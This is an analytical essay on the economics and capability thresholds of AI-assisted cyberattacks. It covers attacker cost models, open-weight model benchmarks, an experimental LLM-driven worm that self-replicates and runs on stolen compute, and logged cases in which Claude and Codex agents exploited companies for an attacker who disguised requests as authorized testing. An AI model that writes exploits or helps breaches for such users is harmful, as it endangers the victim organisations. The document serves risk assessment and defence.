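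An attacker may need only one unpatched machine in a hundred. Abbasi puts the 9% at roughly 47 million instances, but many of these are presumably on machines that no outsider can reach, so the figure overstates the number of easy targets. Qualys also sells automated patching, so it has an interest in showing that people can't patch fast enough by hand. Even so, both measures got worse in 2025, and an attacker who has only month-old exploits can still expect to find unpatched systems.

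### Why attackers keep using old exploits

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) argue in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* that attackers who go after large numbers of ordinary machines are *work-averse*, meaning that they keep using an old exploit while it is still profitable and build or buy another only when too few vulnerable machines are left. Building a new exploit has a high fixed cost, while reusing an old one costs very little. Standard security advice instead assumes that if an attacker can exploit a flaw, somebody eventually will.

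In their model, an exploit works on a fraction *θ* of *N* machines at first. Owners install fixes at a rate *λ*, so after a time *t* the number still vulnerable is

*Nθ*e^(−*λt*).

Allodi and colleagues cite research in which it could take more than six months for owners to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If it takes exactly six months, half the targets remain after about 55 days and 1% after a year. The attacker's income shrinks at the same rate. Meanwhile, a new exploit would cost *C* to build and would open up *M* further machines, each worth *r*. The best time to introduce it is

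*T* = (1/*δ*) log[*C*/*r* − *δM*/(*λ* + *δ*)],

where *δ* is the rate at which the attacker discounts later income. The formula applies when the bracket is at least 1. A more expensive exploit lengthens the wait, and more valuable or more numerous new targets shorten it. A second flaw in the same version of the same program opens up no new machines at all, because the first exploit already works on them. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per software version and ignore the other flaws, that they will prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and that they will usually wait more than 100 days before changing.

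Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on attacks that Symantec's security products had detected on more than a million machines over up to three years. They looked at pairs of attacks on similar machines. The theory predicts that the two attacks will most often use the same flaw, less often use different flaws in different versions of a program, and least often use different flaws in the same version. Pairs that used the same flaw were the most common for every type of software. The predicted order of the other two kinds held for browser plug-ins but was unclear for servers. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, estimated the typical life of an exploit at two years.

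Internet Explorer was an exception. Attackers used two flaws in the same version, published 98 days apart. The researchers found that the code for one exploit was essentially a rearrangement of the code for the other. The second exploit had taken almost no work to develop, so attackers had no reason to wait until the first stopped being useful.

This exception matters more for AI than the rule does. If an AI model makes most exploits nearly as easy to build as to copy, *C* falls and attackers have less reason to wait. In the limit, Allodi and colleagues' model reduces to the all-powerful attacker that the standard advice assumes. An AI model that can easily adapt exploits could therefore lead mass attackers to switch flaws sooner and use more of them per product. Nobody has yet tested this prediction with AI. If it is right, it puts at risk systems whose owners have unknowingly relied on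 attackers avoiding extra work.

There are reasons for caution about the theory itself. The researchers collected the data by July 2013, when attacks on browsers and their plug-ins made up a large share of all attacks. With all the controls included, the regression explains only about 13% of the variation in the number of attacked machines. The records also show attempts that Symantec detected, and an old automated attack can keep trying machines long after anyone has decided that it is profitable. Allodi and colleagues consider another explanation, that only a few people can write exploits and they have limited time. They think the competitive underground markets in exploits are evidence against it. The choice between the two explanations hardly matters here, because a capable model would relieve a shortage of skilled people as well as lower the cost of their work.

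The theory may still hold despite recent figures that seem to show faster attacks. According to Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report key takeaways* (2026), the median time from a flaw's publication to its appearance on the KEV list fell from 8.5 days to 5 in 2025. But a flaw qualifies for the list once a single group is known to have exploited it, and thousands of slower attackers may follow months later with the same exploit.

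Attackers' use of AI in 2025 also suggests that they avoid extra work. In Verizon's data, the median attacker used or researched AI assistance for 15 different techniques, mostly familiar ones. For AI-assisted malware, the median technique already had 55 known examples of malware using it. Less than 2.5% involved a technique with one known example or none. These attackers mostly used models for familiar work, so the capability a model needs to be useful to them is fairly low. However, the data end before the 2026 models were released, so they can't show what attackers would do with a much better model.

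### When an exploit pays

The security researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley made a more general point, that many attacks are possible but don't pay. An attack can succeed regularly and still lose money if the attacker has to spend more on the failures than the successes bring in. A simple rule shows when this happens. Suppose that an exploit costs *F* to build or buy and the attacker tries it on *N* targets. Each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, and each success is worth *v*. The exploit pays when

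*N*(*pv* − *c*) > *F*.

Suppose, using invented values, that 2% of attempts succeed, each success is worth $10, and each attempt costs 5 cents. An attempt then brings in 20 cents on average, which leaves 15 cents after costs. The table shows how many targets the attacker needs and how that number changes with the other values, which are also invented.

| Cost of exploit | Success rate | Value of a success | Cost per attempt | Targets needed |
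|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2% | $10 | $0.05 | about 6,700 |
| $100,000 | 2% | $10 | $0.05 | about 670,000 |
| $1,000 | 1% | $10 | $0.05 | 20,000 |
| $1,000 | 0.5% | $10 | $0.05 | never pays |
| $100,000 | 2% | $1,000 | $0.05 | about 5,000 |

Halving the success rate triples the number of targets needed. At 0.5%, each attempt only breaks even, so no number of targets can recover the cost of the exploit. Florêncio and Herley had this kind of attack in mind. A defender who considers only what is technically possible would worry about it, even though a criminal who had calculated the returns would not attempt it.

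The BeyondTrust flaw left about 8,500 servers exposed. At the values in the first row, that is enough servers to cover the cost of a $1,000 exploit but far too few for a $100,000 one. A server that gives access to a whole company's computers is surely worth more than $10, and at the $1,000 in the last row, the $100,000 exploit is profitable too. Once a working exploit was on GitHub, *F* was close to zero for later attackers, who could profit from a handful of targets.

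Time matters because *N* shrinks as owners patch their servers. If they patch 90% of the 8,500 servers in six months, fixing the same share of the remaining servers each day, fewer than 6,700 are left after 19 days. An attacker who needs three weeks to build the $1,000 exploit would be too late, but could still act in time by using a model to build it in two days. A faster model can therefore make an attack worthwhile even if a person could have built the same exploit more slowly. Speed matters much less for flaws that owners leave open for years.

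The risk of getting caught is another cost. If each attempt carries a one-in-a-million chance of a loss the attacker would value at $150,000, that risk adds 15 cents to the cost of each attempt and eliminates the profit in the first row. Running the model privately avoids the developer's logs, but the attacker could still be caught through the victim's logs or by the police.

The operator's skill affects several parts of the rule. An expert can correct a model's mistakes, which raises *p*, and may need the model for only one tedious step. A novice needs a model that notices its own mistakes. In either case, the model only has to make an unprofitable attack profitable for that person.

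### What a model costs

An attacker can use a model once to build an exploit, which an ordinary script then tries on every target. In that case, the model is part of the fixed cost *F*. The attacker can also run the model separately on each target, which makes it part of *c*.

AISI calculated from developers' advertised prices that a run on one of its simulated networks, with a budget of 100 million tokens, cost roughly $85 with either Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Running even V4-Pro for that long against each target would cost about six times the 20 cents that an attempt earns in the invented example. For low-value targets, an attacker therefore has to use the model once to write the exploit and a script to do the rest.

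Ransomware is at the other extreme. Verizon reports that 31% of victims paid, and that the median payment was $139,875. If every payment equaled the median, a successful attack would bring in about $43,000 on average. An $85 run would then cover its cost if one run in 500 led to a successful attack. This estimate is rough because it uses the median payment instead of the mean and leaves out every cost except the model. AISI's simulations also start after the attacker has reached the network. But the margin is so large that the difference between $85 and $46 can't matter much to a ransomware group, which would gain more from a higher success rate.

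An attacker could run V4-Pro 71 times for the price of one Opus run. Whether the extra runs make up for its weaker performance depends on why it fails. If each run has an independent 5% chance of success, 71 runs have a 97% chance of at least one success, but if the model can't do one of the steps, all 71 will fail there. AISI couldn't tell from its results whether models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a step or because they lost track of a long plan. It did find that V4-Pro got less far through the simulated corporate network than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been at the frontier. On that network, V4-Pro's low price doesn't yet seem to make up for its weaker performance.

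Where the failures happen also matters. Someone building an exploit can try it on a private copy of the software, where a thousand failures waste only money and time, but on a victim's live network each failure may set off an alarm. AISI's simulations have no active defenders and no penalty for triggering alerts, so its cost figures apply better to private testing than to a real intrusion. Cheap, unreliable models will probably become useful first for work that an attacker can do in private.

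The best evidence that some cheaper models have reached this point comes from XBOW's August tests, on which Albert Ziegler based his remark about net value. CyberScoop reports that mid-priced models could by then do most moderately complex tasks that required them to act on their own. However, the most detailed results are for GPT-5.5, a closed model. It missed 10% of the flaws in XBOW's tests, while GPT-5 missed 40%. It also did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it, which matters because people attacking a company's website usually don't have the code.

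XBOW found that interacting with the running site mattered more than having the source code. Mythos Preview, which was excellent at finding flaws in code, also did much worse without a live site. XBOW has its customers' permission to test their sites, but a criminal needs the same interaction and has to avoid being noticed. "Net value" for a security company is therefore good evidence that the models work and weaker evidence that they are worth using for crime, although Ziegler believes they are.

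### Amateurs, criminal groups and states

Attackers also differ in what they want and how much risk they accept. *Evaluating Attacker Risk Behavior in an Internet of Things Ecosystem* (Galinkin, Carter and Mancoridis, 2021) describes a range from brash, unskilled amateurs and criminals to stealthy, patient groups like those that governments run. Of the groups Mandiant encountered in 2025, 41% were after money and 16% were spying. Mandiant could not establish the goal of another 37%, so these shares are only a rough guide.

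Skill is the main thing an amateur lacks. Some amateurs want recognition more than money, so an attack can be worthwhile for them even if it loses money. Amateurs can choose whichever target turns out to be easy, and many don't think hard about being caught. They need a model that can take a vague instruction, work out the steps and recover when one fails. The threshold for an amateur therefore depends more on how long the model can keep going without help than on how difficult an exploit it can write. The hacker in Addis Ababa had found such models by the time of Opus 4.5.

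Criminal groups can pay others to do what they can't do themselves. One group breaks into many networks by simple means and passes the access on to another, which steals the data or encrypts it. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Kutscher's (2026) *M-Trends 2026*, an article introducing Mandiant's report. The time is so short because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in. With this division of labour, a model is useful if it can do one group's part more cheaply than the people who do it now, even if it can't carry out a whole attack. Irregular makes the same argument about expert bottlenecks and concludes that it is a mistake to wait for full autonomy.

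Criminals' technical needs vary. One of the groups that spread the Akira ransomware gets in through known flaws in network equipment. The group behind the Oracle thefts probably used a zero-day to steal documents from many companies, then sent them extortion demands. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56% of the flaws newly linked to ransomware in 2025 were discovered because someone was already exploiting them as zero-days. That percentage is based on a small number of flaws and doesn't measure how many victims were attacked through each one. Still, it shows that some criminals can afford an expensive exploit when it works on enough rich targets, as the break-even rule would predict.

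The rule also shows why the attacker scarcity that Irregular describes could stop protecting small companies. If each target costs less to attack, attackers can accept targets that are worth less. So far, experts' lack of interest has protected small companies only from expert attacks, not from ordinary crime. Small and medium-sized businesses suffered 7,152 of the breaches in Verizon's data, close to a third of the total, and the attackers' motive was money in all of them.

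A state usually wants one particular target, so it can't move on to an easier one. With *N* equal to one, the rule becomes *pv* − *c* > *F*, and the value of a rival government's secrets may justify almost any cost. A state also wants to stay hidden. Mandiant's clients took a median of 122 days to detect spies in their networks, compared with nine days for ransomware. A state that gets caught can lose its access, the exploit and the methods it used elsewhere. It already employs people who can find flaws, so a model that writes ordinary exploits adds speed but few new possibilities. To change which targets a state can reach, a model would need to find flaws that the state's experts miss, or work undetected for months. Having a model as good as the defenders' best may matter much more to a state than to a criminal with a list of unpatched servers.

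AI companies' own danger thresholds only partly reflect these differences. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, compares the thresholds at which its members promise extra tests or safeguards. Most of these thresholds concern help for novices or attacks that need no human, and nearly every company also mentions the discovery of zero-days. The frameworks generally don't cover what highly skilled groups might do with a model, although the Forum acknowledges that these groups could cause the greatest harm. They also don't specify how to count a small amount of help given to a large number of novices.

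These thresholds are high because they are meant for extreme risks. Meta's first one requires a model to break into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish without help, when logins are protected by a second check besides the password. If organisations fully fix only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list, few real networks can be that well protected. A model could fall well short of Meta's threshold and still be all a criminal needs to break into less protected networks.

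## Attacking exposed systems through flaws already known

Attackers can often break into a poorly protected network without discovering anything new. They look for a machine with an unpatched flaw, a factory password or a careless setting, and use what others have published about it. To help, a model has to recognise the software on the machine, match it to a known weakness, and make existing instructions work on that system. In 2024, open-weight models failed completely at a test of the last step.

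### From GPT-4 to Kimi

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 disclosed flaws in open-source software, including WordPress plug-ins and Python packages. Each model was given a description of each flaw and five tries at exploiting it, using a 91-line program that let it browse websites, type commands and edit files. GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15, or 87%. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models, the largest of them Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, exploited none. Eleven of the flaws became public after GPT-4's training data ended, and it exploited nine of those, so it wasn't just repeating memorised attacks.

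Without the descriptions, GPT-4 correctly identified five of the 15 flaws but could exploit only one. The published descriptions had supplied much of the knowledge it needed, which is why this kind of attack has a low capability threshold.

Attacks were already fairly cheap. A run cost $3.52 on average and succeeded 40% of the time, which comes to $8.80 per success. Fang and colleagues compared this with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. The open-weight models seemed to fail because they used tools badly, and a lower price would not have helped with that.

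CAISI measured how capable open-weight models had become by late 2025. It used CVE-Bench, a newer test in which a model attacks web applications with published flaws.

| Model | Type | Released | CVE-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open-weight | January 2025 | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Open-weight | May 2025 | 36.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Open-weight | August 2025 | 36.7% |
| OpenAI gpt-oss | Open-weight | August 2025 | 42.2% |
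| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open-weight | November 2025 | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | May 2025 | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 65.6% |

The best open-weight score in the table almost doubled in ten months. Kimi K2 Thinking was still 16 points behind Opus 4, which came out more than five months earlier. But a model that can exploit half of a set of published flaws is already useful to an attacker who doesn't care which website he gets into.

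In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI treated CVE-Bench as a "historical" benchmark and published no result for GLM-5.2, so the table has no newer score. Judging from other tests, GLM-5.2 would probably do at least as well on CVE-Bench as the closed models in the table, because it matched Opus 4.6, which is much stronger than Opus 4, in CAISI's overall hacking rating. The models still differed on CAISI's harder collection of hacking puzzles, where GLM-5.2 solved 39%, Opus 4.8 48% and GPT-5.5 more than 70%.

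The security company Forescout ran a test closer to what a beginner would do. It asked eight models from early 2026 to write working exploits for two small programs from a public hacking game, using prompts that imitated an inexperienced attacker's. Four models broke the easier program, but only Opus 4.6 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 broke both. Among the other open-weight models, GLM-5 broke only the easier program, while DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 only made it crash. A year earlier, 93% of the 50 models that Forescout tried had failed to build exploits, and the few that succeeded needed a researcher to carry out their instructions by hand.

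Players have posted solutions to such games online, so the models may have memorized some of them. That would ruin a test of finding new flaws, but it matters less here because a remembered solution is just as useful as an original one to an attacker who relies on known flaws.

### A worm that ran on a 2025 model

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Toronto and partner institutions, reports the fullest test of an open-weight model on known flaws. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so owners can stop them by fixing the flaws those exploits use. The Toronto worm instead used a language model to examine each machine and decide how to attack it.

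The paper doesn't name the model but describes it as an open-weight model published in 2025, used with no extra training, that fits on a single Nvidia A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Nicolas Papernot, who supervised the project, declined to identify it, according to The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks*. The model is much smaller than GLM-5.2, and researchers had generally thought models of its size too unreliable for long attacks. Such models forget passwords they found earlier, repeat failed attempts, and make mistakes in code.

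Guan and colleagues compensated with an elaborate *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It split the attack into phases and gave the model one narrow question at a time. One request produced a plan, another checked the plan against earlier failures, and another chose the next action. The harness stored useful discoveries, such as passwords, and shared them among the worm's copies. It also looked up published information about flaws and supplied advice suited to the situation. The 91-line program in the 2024 test gave its models far less help, so comparing the two tests does not cleanly measure progress in open-weight models.

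The target was a simulated company network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers and devices such as a camera and a printer. Each machine had at least one planted weakness. Eleven of the flaws were on CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used, including the Windows flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry outbreak and the one that let intruders into the credit agency Equifax. Other machines had default passwords, administrative pages that required no login, or websites that passed visitors' input to a database without checking it. Three machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model was trained.

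The researchers released the worm 15 times and let it run for seven days each time without human help. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. It therefore controlled 70% of the network and infected 62%. The paper gives the share controlled as 73.8%, apparently because it divides by the number of weaknesses found instead of the number of machines.

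The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts, but only 44% of attempts at exploitation succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had chosen a suitable attack but made a mistake in carrying it out, such as misplacing a quotation mark. The worm spread anyway because new copies kept returning to machines that earlier copies had failed to break into. On the three machines with recent flaws, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts after reading public advisories. For two of the three, the material it read included exploit instructions, so this was closer to following instructions than to working out an exploit from a fix.

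The simulated network was easier to attack than a real company's would be. No machine ran antivirus software or an active firewall, and nobody was watching for intruders. Every machine could reach every other one, whereas many companies divide their networks so that a break-in doesn't spread. Every machine was also vulnerable, so the worm never wasted time on a well-maintained one. It started on a machine it already controlled inside the network, and the experiment didn't test whether it could get in from the internet. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network and made no effort to hide, so a company with ordinary monitoring would have had a good chance of noticing its many failed attempts. But a criminal would add the concealment features that the researchers deliberately left out.

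The researchers also claim that the worm can run on stolen computing power by copying the language model to any victim's machine with a suitable chip, but the main experiment didn't fully test this. In its 15 runs, the model ran on the researchers' own chips. They tested the theft of computing power separately, on machines to which they had given the worm full access, and it set up a working copy of the model in 22 of 32 attempts. Each part has worked, but the worm hasn't yet completed the full cycle from beginning to end.

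None of this undermines the narrower finding that a small open-weight model with a good harness can exploit old flaws and bad settings on many different machines. The harness took a team of researchers to build, and they have not released it. Gadi Evron, who co-created an open-source harness for security research and runs an AI security company, said in CSO Online's *AI worm prototype shows attackers don't need Mythos* (2026) that new models "can achieve in a prompt what previously took a harness". If he is right, the expertise that went into the Toronto harness should matter less with each generation of models.

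### One man and at least 14 companies

The hacker in Addis Ababa had no such harness and used Claude Code and Codex, the ordinary programming agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* reports that his Claude installation had belonged to a software developer who used it to design websites. Someone broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026, and two weeks later its entire contents were on a machine the hacker controlled. His files contained other stolen copies of Claude.

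According to HEAL Security, the attacker supplied the targets as lists of addresses or as searches on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Claude then worked out what software each target was running, looked up weaknesses, wrote exploits for flaws that were already public, and collected data and passwords. After each success, Claude wrote a report estimating what the stolen data was worth, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The models objected most often when he asked how to make money from the data. The logs don't show whether he made any.

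OALABS has unusually direct evidence of what the model did, because the logs contain the man's prompts and the model's reasoning. But the logs don't show how often a typical beginner would succeed. OALABS has the files only because he left them on somebody else's server, and the published accounts don't include the number of companies he attacked without getting in.

Two sources suggest, without having tested it, that an open-weight model could have done as well. Uren names Qwen 3.6, and an editor's note in the OALABS report says that less restrictive models such as Kimi could probably replicate the attacks.

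An experiment from Palisade Research comes closest to testing Uren's suggestion. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), models had to break into a vulnerable web application, extract login details, and set up a working copy of a language model on the machine. Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on one A100 GPU, succeeded in 33% of attempts, the same rate as GPT-5.4. GPT-5 never succeeded and Opus 4 succeeded in only 6% of attempts, but Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%.

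Opus 4.5, which did most of the hacker's work, came out between Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, whose success rates of 6% and 81% are too far apart to say where it would fall. If it did as well as Opus 4.6, the assumption least favourable to Uren, and the rates carried over to real companies, someone using Opus would need about 17 attempts to break into 14 of them, and someone using Qwen would need about 42. The 25 extra attempts would be a nuisance for a hacker who could find plenty of targets with a search engine. They would matter much more if each failure risked exposing him, or if Qwen kept failing at the same kind of target. The Palisade task also includes installing a language model on the victim's server, which the hacker had no reason to do.

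The case is stronger for GLM-5.2. AISI and Irregular put its hacking ability between Opus 4.5's and Opus 4.6's, according to Epoch AI. RAND also used Opus 4.6, along with a Sonnet model, when it found that agents could solve its hacking puzzles for novices, each in less than an hour and with little guidance. GLM-5.2's refusals wouldn't have stopped the hacker either. The model refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but none of ten exploit-building tasks, and he already disguised his requests as authorised security testing.

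Using GLM-5.2 would have been less convenient for him, because he was using Claude at other people's expense, while GLM-5.2 needs expensive hardware, such as the eight data-centre chips Saxe mentioned. This may be one reason attackers still seem to prefer closed models. In August, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that hackers of every skill level were mostly using closed models, based on logs that Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, had recovered. However, Talos worked from records that cloud-based tools leave behind, so it would have missed anyone who ran a model privately and kept no such records.

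### What AI added to the FortiGate campaign

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries. FortiGates are Fortinet firewalls that sit between an organisation's network and the internet. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes the attacker as a person or small group of low to medium skill who used at least two commercial AI services.

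AWS did not see the attacker exploit any FortiGate flaw. The attacker scanned the internet for devices whose management page was open to anyone, and tried commonly reused passwords on those without two-factor authentication. AI was hardly necessary for that step and contributed more before and after it. It wrote scripts to decode the stolen settings files, which contained more passwords and a map of the network behind each firewall. It also wrote a tool for surveying those networks and produced attack plans with instructions and estimates of the time needed and the chance of success. In one case the attacker gave a model the complete internal layout of a victim's network, with working passwords, and asked how to get into the remaining systems.

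The attacker reached the central login systems of several organisations and copied complete sets of credentials. AWS thinks an operation of this size would previously have needed a larger and more skilled team. The attacker's scripts and plans, which AWS found on a publicly accessible server, support part of this judgement because they show how much code the AI had written. The code was clumsy and broke in unusual cases, but it was good enough for this attacker.

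The FortiGate attacker's attempts to exploit known flaws inside victims' networks mostly failed. The attacker's own notes record that targets had installed the fixes, closed the connections the attacks needed, or were running versions the flaws didn't affect. When a plan from the AI didn't fit, the attacker couldn't repair it and usually moved on to an easier victim. The hacker in Addis Ababa seems to have been no more skilled, but his agents ran the commands themselves and adjusted when something went wrong. The FortiGate attacker seems to have used AI more for code and advice, which may explain part of the difference. But some targets were well maintained, and no method based on known flaws would have worked on them.

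This attacker used AI mostly for ordinary programming, and open-weight models were already quite good at that. In CAISI's late-2025 tests, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56% of a set of real software-engineering problems, compared with 63% for GPT-5. An open-weight model could probably have written these scripts before the campaign began, even if its advice on attacking a network would have been worse.

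### Whether scripts were already enough

Criminals were breaking into neglected systems long before language models could help them, so perhaps no AI threshold matters for these attacks. A second campaign against FortiGates, which researchers called FortiBleed, supports this view. By 19 June 2026, the attackers had compromised 86,644 devices (The Hacker News, 2026), about 140 times as many as in the campaign AWS described. Generic administrator accounts and Fortinet's built-in accounts made up 63% of the compromised logins. The attackers tried 3,639 combinations of user name and password on more than 320,000 login pages, as Paganini (2026) reports in *FortiBleed Exposes Global Credential-Spraying Operation*. A simple script can do this without AI, even if the attackers used AI for other parts of the operation.

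The objection is right about systems that still use a factory password. Attackers need no AI to break into them, so the sufficiency threshold is zero, defenders never had a head start, and keeping a model away from attackers does not protect these systems. Much the same is true of a widely exploited flaw with a reliable public exploit. WannaCry infected hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 with one built-in exploit, months after Microsoft had published the fix.

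Scripts do less well when machines differ from one another, because a script can attack only the weaknesses its author foresaw. The Toronto worm's success rate, averaged over the machines, was 55% against general weaknesses, which had no ready-made exploit, and 52% against catalogued flaws. The worm also did about as well without standard attack tools as with them. These results suggest that the model was doing something a collection of exploits could not.

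The result would be more convincing if the researchers had also released a conventional worm, loaded with public exploits, on the same network. They argue that such a worm couldn't adapt to unfamiliar settings, which is plausible, but with 11 well-known flaws among 33 machines it might still have spread fairly far. The 2024 study compared its models with two existing security tools, ZAP and Metasploit, and neither tool succeeded against any flaw. That comparison is weak because the tools weren't suited to several of the flaws and couldn't be run on them.

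The better answer to the objection is that running the scripts takes skill. Someone has to choose the right tool, understand the error message when it fails, and decide what to do once inside. FortiBleed had several operators to do this. The man in Addis Ababa left most of it to Claude, and the FortiGate attacker used AI for writing and planning that would otherwise have required skilled colleagues. In the break-even rule, such help lowers the cost of each attempt and raises a beginner's success rate. More people can therefore make use of access to systems that were already exposed.

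### Who can do this with an open-weight model

By June 2026, when the Toronto paper appeared, an open-weight model was capable enough for skilled attackers who could build a good harness, at least against vulnerable, poorly watched networks. This was probably true earlier, since the model came out in 2025 and a capable group could have built a similar harness then. Such a group could also have done much of this work by hand, so the model mainly let it work faster and attack more machines at once.

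The date is harder to determine for an attacker with little skill and only an ordinary agent. Kimi K2.5, released in late January 2026, is the earliest reasonable candidate because it succeeded on both of Forescout's programs. But those programs were very small, and Uren cites an independent evaluation that found the model weaker than Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.2, which anyone could download from 16 June, is a safer choice because it was about as capable as the model that had enabled a beginner to break into real companies. Open models had therefore probably crossed the threshold by then, less than seven months after Opus 4.5 came out.

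"Probably" is needed because nobody has published a test in which an unskilled person uses GLM-5.2 against realistic systems and the model chooses its own way in. Hardware is also still an obstacle for a beginner working alone. He could rent the model from a hosting company, but then someone else might again be keeping logs of what he does.

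## Turning a published fix into an exploit

An attacker who relies on other people's exploits has to wait for somebody to publish one, and for many flaws nobody does. The fix is easier to get, because the software's maker has to distribute it. A skilled person can often use the fix to work out how to attack systems that don't have it yet. Until recently few people had that skill, so most users could take a few weeks to update without much risk.

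### What a fix gives away

Suppose a program copies text from a web page into a reserved area of memory without checking that the text fits. A programmer fixes this by adding a check. Anyone who compares the two versions will see the new check and can guess that overlong text causes trouble in the old version. Security researchers call this comparison *patch diffing*. It narrows the search for the flaw from millions of lines of code to the few that changed. The attacker must then produce a proof of concept and turn it into an exploit.

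Software makers try to limit how much they reveal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes security fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Mozilla also keeps the related bug reports private until most users have the update, as Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) explain in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. It has gone back to withholding its regression tests until a fix ships, as Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии*. These tests check that an old flaw hasn't returned, so they can also show an attacker how to trigger it. But the changed code stays visible, and a survey of past fixes in *PoCEvolve* (2026) found that it's common to have only the fix to work from.

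The patch gap also begins at different times for open-source and closed-source software. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's source code before it ships the version that contains them. The median delay was 19 days for the fixes that Xiao and colleagues studied at Anthropic, and users couldn't install a fix during that time. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of Windows, so attackers usually see a fix only when customers can install it, on the second Tuesday of the month. Attackers then have to study the compiled program, which is much harder to read than source code. A customer who updates the same evening has hardly any patch gap.

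Both arrangements were tolerable while patch diffing took experts weeks. In a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. The public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in widely used network equipment, took about two weeks. The WannaCry outbreak came 59 days after Microsoft's fix. Its makers used an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency, so the 59 days are weak evidence of how long an expert needs to write one and better evidence of how long users had to update before a mass attack. But the delay was never dependable. The other nine flaws in Mandiant's analysis took less than a month, and somebody posted the BeyondTrust exploit four days after the company announced the fix.

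The small number of experts probably protected users as much as the slowness of the work did. An expert who needs three weeks per exploit can build about 17 a year. Firefox 158 alone fixed 77 flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026), so experts would never have worked on most fixes. A model with the same skill removes this limit, because attackers can run as many copies as they can pay for.

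### Anthropic's test on Firefox and Windows

In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues published results from testing Claude models on 18 Firefox fixes and 21 Windows fixes, with the models' safeguards switched off.

The Firefox fixes were all in the browser's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages and is the most common entry point for attacks on browsers. Mozilla had shipped them in February and March. For each fix, a model received the changed code, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating, and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed the regression test and gave the model no internet access. Each of the six models had three attempts per fix, with three million tokens per attempt.

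To pass the first stage, a model had to crash the old engine with an input that didn't crash the repaired one. It then had three more attempts to turn the crash into an exploit that read a random secret from a file web programs shouldn't be able to reach. The exploit also had to fail on the repaired engine, so a model couldn't pass by using an unrelated flaw.

Mythos Preview produced proofs of concept for 14 of the 18 fixes and exploits for eight. Opus 4.8, which is publicly available, produced 11 proofs of concept and two exploits. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 produced one exploit each, and Opus 4.5 produced two proofs of concept and no exploits. Opus 4.8 was therefore fairly close to Mythos Preview at finding the flaw a fix had repaired, but far behind at exploiting it.

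Mythos Preview produced its first proof of concept after about 12 minutes and had 13 within 40 minutes. It finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla published the fix that the first exploit was based on 18 days before it shipped Firefox 148, so an attacker with the model could have used the exploit for more than two weeks before users of the standard version of Firefox could install the fix.

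The researchers then gave the three best models 50 attempts at a proof of concept for each fix. Mythos Preview succeeded every time for seven of the 18 fixes, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. Reliability matters less to an attacker who can test exploits in private.

The Windows test was harder because the models had no source code. They worked from the compiled programs before and after each fix, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short public description of the flaw. All 21 flaws were in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and could let someone with a limited account take full control of the machine. Microsoft had fixed them in January and February 2026, after every tested model's training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised an answer.

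Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, Opus 4.8 with 15, and Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 with 13 each. All of Mythos Preview's crashes came within six hours and cost about $2,200 in total. It then built eight exploits that gained full control, for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model built one, though Opus 4.8 several times produced most of the parts it needed but failed to combine them.

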